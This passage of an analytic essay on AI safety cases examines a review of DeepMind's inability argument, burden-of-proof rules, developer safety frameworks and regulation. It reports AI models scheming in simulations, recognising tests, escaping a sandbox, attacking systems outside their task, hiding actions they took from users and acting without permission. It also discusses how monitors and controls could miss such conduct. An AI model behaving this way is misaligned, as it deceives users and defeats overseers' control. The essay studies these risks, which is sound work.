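The reviewers challenged the first branch with examples of people causing great harm under ordinary oversight without special stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after it deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

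Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, so it is a weaker counter-example than CrowdStrike. DeepMind could object that both incidents were accidents, while its safety case concerns deliberate scheming. But a saboteur would need to get only one such change through review, and could then pass it off as a mistake. The examples are therefore good evidence that a model might need less stealth than DeepMind assumed.

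The reviewers also noted that the top claim in DeepMind's diagram, that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm, was broader than its argument, which covered only harm through scheming. Their own list of ways to cause severe harm included ordinary unreliability. In one example, a coding assistant suggests a settings change that makes an outage more likely, a colleague approves it, and Google's cloud services fail for hospitals and payment companies. The assistant needs neither stealth nor situational awareness to cause this. Even a perfect argument that the hospital's agent cannot scheme would therefore provide very little evidence about whether it will cause accidents.

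On the second branch, the reviewers counted the eleven situational-awareness tests as about three distinct tests, because nine of them depended on the ability to notice that a task required a change to a configuration file. Most tests also lasted only a single session, whereas a model in use might learn about its surroundings over many sessions or from documents that staff give it.

The reviewers weighed the results much as Kaur does with likelihood ratios, but stated their conclusions in words because they considered any numbers too subjective. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model did not reliably show the two abilities on these tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use.

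The reviewers concluded that tests of the product alone cannot justify deploying a system capable of severe harm, because such tests leave four questions open:

- whether the company will control changes to the model after the tests
- whether the testing software works and is safe from tampering by the model
- whether managers will maintain oversight under commercial pressure
- whether staff have the skills and the safety culture to act on warnings

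A developer needs evidence about both its system and its own processes. A company can launch a system despite its testers' unease, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update, and a good process does not guarantee a good product.

### What the review leaves open

The reviewers judged the case as if Google DeepMind had used it to decide on a deployment, but they could not establish this, and DeepMind may have meant it mainly as research. In September 2025, version 3.0 of DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* still described the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory and set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. If the case was a research exercise, its gaps are much less alarming, but it also provides less evidence that the model was safe to use.

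The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and no access to its internal documents, some of which might have answered their objections. Some of the reviewers had not worked on a safety case before. They set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, which is a sensible way to find weaknesses but does not produce a balanced estimate of the danger. They do not claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro would have caused severe harm.

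Some of the reviewers' standards would be difficult for any language model to meet. They hold that a finished safety case should have no unresolved defeaters, except residual doubts whose risks someone has assessed and accepted. They also cite failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which testing alone cannot demonstrate. These standards may be right for a system that could cause a catastrophe. If they are, it is reasonable to conclude that no developer can yet write an adequate safety case for such a system. The reviewers say much the same when they attribute the gaps to the state of the field.

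DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply, although the reviewers gave it a chance to comment on a draft. It has continued to monitor the two abilities, and the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* includes a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness.

Later Gemini models may be harder to defend with an inability argument. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a commentary on one of them, reports that DeepMind saw gains in machine learning research and misalignment tests but judged the model too inconsistent to reach the threshold, without giving details. Inconsistency is a weak basis for claiming inability, because a model that succeeds once in 20 attempts can do the task, and a company that runs it thousands of times a day should expect it to succeed often.

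On trustworthiness, *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports misbehaviour by Gemini models in about 2% to 3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when an automated red team pushed for it. The models sometimes recognised that they were in a test, which usually made them act more safely, so the rates could be higher in real use. Given these rates, a developer cannot treat misaligned behaviour as purely hypothetical, and has more reason to make sure its inability and control arguments are sound.

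### Exposing assumptions or defending a decision

Supporters of safety cases value them mainly because developers have to write down assumptions they would otherwise leave unstated. Goemans and colleagues point out that developers already rely on inability arguments when they release a model after clean tests, often without stating the argument. The DeepMind review is good evidence for this view. The reviewers could challenge the comparison with employees because DeepMind had published it, and they praised the case for being more explicit than most public justifications.

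Critics worry that a developer that has already decided to release a system will write whatever case supports the decision. This has happened with conventional machines. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft that had a safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They treated this long negative result as proof of the safety they were supposed to investigate.

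Haddon-Cave proposed "risk cases", which would direct attention to how a system could fail. Clymer and colleagues want regulators to review both a risk case and a safety case. Independent experts would argue that the AI system is dangerous, the developer would argue that it is safe, and the regulator would decide. The regulator would also fund the independent experts, so that the risk case received at least as much expert effort as the safety case.

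Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and that authorities including Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. That history is a reason for caution, but it does not show that combining the two would fail for AI. The external reviewers of DeepMind's case wrote three counter-cases that worked much like risk cases and contain some of the reviewers' most useful objections.

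Feakins and colleagues also report that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has criticised safety cases for their "epistemic effects", meaning how they affect people's reasoning. He would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues partly share his concern. They call a case that merely confirms a decision "paper safety", and they think AI developers risk producing such cases because they have adopted only part of the method.

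In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. They identify hazards, eliminate the ones they can, and reduce the rest. They keep a hazard log and record who accepts the risk that remains. Under a British principle, that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", so they keep reducing it until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

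AI safety cases have mostly focused on the decision to release a finished model. Feakins and colleagues criticize developers for then presenting the model as safe because they cannot find anything wrong with it. They compare this with aircraft, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, not because the planes did not crash in tests. Engineers do test engines by firing birds into them, but this is only one of many steps.

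If the developer followed this advice, the hospital would have more than a list of tests that found no problems. The developer could start a hazard log before training the agent and ask technicians which old equipment reacts badly to a restart. The log might then include the laboratory machine before anyone built the test network. The developer could also decide early never to give the agent access to the backups, which would remove a hazard it would otherwise have to test for.

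The comparison with aircraft works less well for the model itself, because developers have no theory that predicts how a change in training will alter its behaviour, so they must test the result. Feakins and colleagues cite, as one example of risk reduction, a training method that cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%, according to OpenAI and Apollo Research. Those percentages came from tests, and a model that had learned to recognise the tests could have shown the same improvement without becoming safer.

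## What developers and laws accept as a negative result

A safety case records what the tests support, but somebody still has to decide what to do when the results are too weak to show that a system is safe. One possible rule is to release the system unless testers have shown that it is dangerous, and the opposite is to restrict it until the developer has ruled the danger out.

The two rules can lead to opposite decisions about the hospital's agent. It caused no harm in 500 simulated emergencies, so nobody has shown a danger, and the first rule allows the hospital to switch it on. But suppose the hospital will accept at most one harmful action in ten years, or one in 1,500 emergencies. The tests rule out only failure rates above one in 167, so the second rule doesn't allow the hospital to switch it on.

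### Who has to supply the evidence

Suppose the first rule releases the agent after 500 clean simulations. The second requires 4,500, enough to support the limit of one in 1,500 at 95% confidence. An agent's chance of release then depends on its true failure rate:

| True failure rate | Released after 500 clean tests | Released after 4,500 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 150 | 3.5% | almost never |
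| 1 in 500 | 37% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,500 (the limit) | 72% | 5% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 85% | 22% |
| 1 in 15,000 | 97% | 74% |

An agent three times worse than the limit passes the shorter test more than a third of the time. It almost always fails the longer test, but 78% of agents that are twice as good as the hospital requires also fail it.

The first rule also rewards a developer for testing less. An agent that fails once in 150 emergencies will probably be caught in 500 tests, but it has an 87% chance of passing 20 without a failure. Under the second rule, a short test gains the developer nothing, which is probably the best reason to put the burden of proof on developers. They also know the system better than anyone else and profit from its release, whereas outside testers have only the time and access they are given to look for dangers.

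Critics reply that nobody knows what proof of safety would look like for a language model, so a rule that demands it amounts to a ban. For modest claims, the rule can require evidence at a stated level of confidence instead of proof, and running 4,500 simulations is feasible. For a catastrophe that must be rarer than one in ten million, no feasible number of tests is enough, so the rule would amount to a ban unless the developer had other evidence, such as evidence that a barrier would work whatever the model did. Some supporters of the rule would accept that result. Others worry that it would hold back careful developers while careless ones elsewhere carried on.

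The choice between the rules depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the system is unsafe, H the harm from releasing an unsafe system, and D the cost of holding back a safe one. Release is the better choice when:

p × H < (1 − p) × D

If H is 100 times D, p must be below 1/101. If H and D are equal, p only has to be below 1/2. The hospital could therefore reasonably let the agent restart servers under the first rule and keep it away from the backups under the second.

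### The case against approval before release

In *Certified Uncertain*, published by the Committee for Justice, a US legal advocacy group, Depp argues that governments should not require developers to get approval before release, since no finite set of tests can rule out misbehaviour. Depp adds that much of the relevant knowledge does not exist before release, because a laboratory cannot list every way a hospital or bank will combine a model with its own data and machines.

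He also expects approval to favour large companies, which can spread the fixed cost of an audit over billions of dollars in revenue. A company could also mislead people by advertising its certificate as proof of safety, and federal approval might remove the right of people the product injures to sue under state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the US Supreme Court barred such claims over the approved design and labelling of a medical device.

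Depp proposes continuous checking instead, modelled on drug manufacturing, where the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats validation as three stages that continue after commercial production begins. He would leave compensation to existing law, with liability based on control and fault. A developer that misrepresented its test results would therefore be treated differently from a hospital that used the agent outside its specified conditions.

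Depp's point about tests is sound, but it does not settle which rule to use. If nobody can be sure that a system is safe, that can be a reason to delay release as well as a reason not to require approval. Learning from failures in use works for a brief loss of access to records, but not for the permanent loss of the backups. The FDA's continuous checks also operate inside an approval system, and Depp acknowledges that the agency's manufacturing rules are legally enforceable.

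The objection about competition is harder to answer, because a developer with one customer needs the same 4,500 simulations as a developer with 200 customers. A regulator could reduce the burden on small developers by maintaining shared simulations, though developers might then train their systems to pass them.

### When a developer cannot rule a capability out

Developers have already used the second rule to decide on safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections to keep it from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed its danger threshold, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had reached that level.

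OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one as opening unprecedented routes. Under the *Preparedness Framework* itself, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a Critical model, it must also sufficiently minimize the risks during development, whether or not it plans a release.

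OpenAI had to apply the stricter requirement to Astra. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet tighter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical level. If the rule had required proof of danger before restricting work, development could have continued as before for those 25 days.

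The confirmation rested on what Astra had done. It scored 100% on a benchmark for exploiting known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. On that test, Astra also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer, and one success of this kind is enough to establish a capability.

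Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the same rule on a smaller scale. OpenAI monitors what its models do with tools and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If an alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing it covers.

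Having failed to rule out the capability, OpenAI needed a different negative safety claim, that safeguards would prevent severe harm. It released Astra on 3 September, initially limiting the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. Its evidence included these results:

- Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get around its restrictions on hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
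- When an automated reviewer rejected one of its actions, Astra never tried to get around the decision.
- In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, Astra never attacked the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Sol tried to in 56% of tests.

In the first result, the model failed to refuse 8.5% of the requests. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would get past the model's refusals at least once 59% of the time, so OpenAI also relies on filters and account monitoring. The other two are negative results, and their strength depends on the number of tests. OpenAI built the last simulation around a failure it already knew about. In a different simulation, from AISI, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its scope.

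Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that developers should publish test results from before and after they add safeguards. In their example, the now outdated models GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70% to 75% of questions about potentially dangerous chemistry correctly. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests based on those questions, and o1 with fewer than 15%. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but answered only 45% of the questions correctly. A reader who saw only the refusals would think o1 and Gemini equally safe, but o1 would be more dangerous if someone stole it and removed its safeguards.

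Bowen and colleagues also criticise Meta for publishing little about one model's weapons tests except that the company had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". This is a negative result under the first rule, but readers cannot judge whether it would satisfy the second without knowing the number of tests or the methods.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas. It was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to train the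 same base model further and use it in later versions.

This is good evidence that internal tests can stop a release, but not that OpenAI follows the second rule. The tests had found the misbehaviour, so the first rule would have stopped the model too. OpenAI may also have given up little commercially. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business because users would not have liked the model. Better evidence for the second rule would be OpenAI holding back a model that customers wanted and that had passed every test, because the tests were too few to rule out serious harm.

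Comparing each model with the last one also does not penalize faults that both share. A hospital that replaced its agent whenever a new version did no worse could use agents with the same dangerous fault for years.

### Policies that developers can rewrite

Developers write most of the rules for accepting a negative result themselves, and can change them. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes a requirement in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy for an "affirmative case" on misaligned models. Anthropic had to identify the most immediate risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels.

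Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), version 3.0 dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on "Risk Reports" and "Frontier Safety Roadmaps". If Anthropic cannot rule out danger, it might therefore publish an account of the risk while continuing development.

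Anthropic can reasonably argue that pausing alone achieves little if a less careful rival takes the lead, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all. AiNews reports that OpenAI's framework has a similar provision, under which OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Neither company has given up delaying altogether. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

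Vague wording makes it hard to hold a company to such a policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve developers' policies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them. Many said only that they "may consider" a major step such as a pause. The scores cover only what companies put in writing, so actual practice could be better or worse. A policy that combined the twelve developers' best commitments on each point would score 54%, so some of the vagueness is avoidable.

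David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and argued in October that new rules would not be enough. He blames a culture of rushing from one launch to the next, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He wants AI companies to have redundant protections like those at nuclear plants and busy airports.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

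OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) would apply the second rule before a model is finished. It calls for structured safety documentation before the company continues any advanced run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Ideally the documents would amount to safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star".

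卜 describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing training runs in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The training team argues that its alignment training, containment and monitoring are adequate. A member of another team then writes a dissent report that identifies flaws in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. A run stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. If someone later finds a flaw that could invalidate the safety case, OpenAI pauses all affected runs.

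Letting any one reviewer veto a run favours caution. If three reviewers each independently have a 50% chance of spotting an unsafe run, at least one will stop it 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a majority vote. But if each also wrongly objects to 10% of safe runs, together they will stop 27% of them. Colleagues who read the same documents are not really independent, so the actual gain is probably smaller. The dissenter is also an employee, unlike the regulator-funded experts that Clymer and colleagues proposed for a risk case.

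The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside or outside the company. It also reports a proposal that would help in interpreting tests that find no problems. Under this proposal, developers would track how often models recognise that they are being tested and set levels of recognition that would block further progress.

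By November, OpenAI had added gates at later stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. During research, models train without live internet access, while teams of OpenAI's strongest models try to break out of the sandbox. The company's Safety Advisory Group and a board committee "may" review the decisions, but are not required to.

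### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act is the most demanding of the main laws. As Depp summarises it, Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, test them adversarially, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Developers can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice.

The Code, published in 2025, comes close to the second rule. Signatories must define in advance what would make a risk unacceptable, and may proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They must also keep a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, later gains in capability and the failure of safeguards. The Code does not set the size of the margin, so a developer could choose one too small to cover the gains from better elicitation. Developers need no government approval before release, though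 the European Commission can demand changes or a withdrawal afterwards.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but it is unclear what would count as a violation. A framework with fewer commitments also gives the developer fewer ways to violate it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents.

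OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 in response to both the European and Californian rules. Its risk assessments apply to released models, and to internal ones only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were still internal to OpenAI.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary US scheme that lets the government test some advanced models for up to 30 days before developers release them to other trusted partners. Depp notes that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September, is also voluntary. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal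 controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

Two Californian bills would go further towards certification. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would let the state's attorney general authorise private bodies to certify AI models, and would give certified developers a defence in some injury lawsuits. That defence is the legal shield Depp warns about. AB 1405 would create a register of AI auditors and set rules for their conduct.

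| Measure | What it produces |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A required process, with documents for the regulator and the developer's own judgement of the risk |
| California SB 53 | Disclosure of a policy that the developer must then follow |
| New York RAISE Act | Disclosure of protocols and incidents |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Voluntary government testing without a power to refuse release |
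| White House accord | Voluntary audit of a company's controls |
| California SB 813, as introduced | Certification by private bodies |
| California AB 1405, as introduced | Oversight of auditors, not of models |

No measure adopted so far certifies that a model will cause harm less often than a stated rate. Authorities can still act after harm occurs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, when the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

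### What the accord's assessors can establish

OpenAI presents its four outside assessors as part of its commitments under the accord. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms for Apollo Research, which will have six people inside the company for four months. They will examine four claims:

1. Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
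2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The first three claims are negative, and the third depends on the fourth. If monitors would miss half of all attempts, a clean record of internal use is much weaker evidence. Apollo could test the fourth claim by using a model trained to attempt subversion as a positive control.

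OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, even if that information is evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Employees would be most likely to know about a test that the company ran but did not report.

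### Proposals at the end of 2026

OpenAI's position has moved towards the second rule. In September it proposed international technical standards for advanced models, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that it did not intend them as a system of licensing, compulsory pre-release testing or approval. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November the company proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building systems beyond agreed limits. The first limit would depend on whether the developer can reliably monitor the model's behaviour. OpenAI argued that common standards would let companies be cautious without falling behind rivals, which would remove the main reason for the exceptions in the developers' own policies.

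The proposal does not settle who would enforce the limits. It would set them partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one in ten chance has a perplexity of about 10, and lower is better. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore stay within the limit while a better harness made it far more capable. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published perplexity figures, because they come from the company's internal code.
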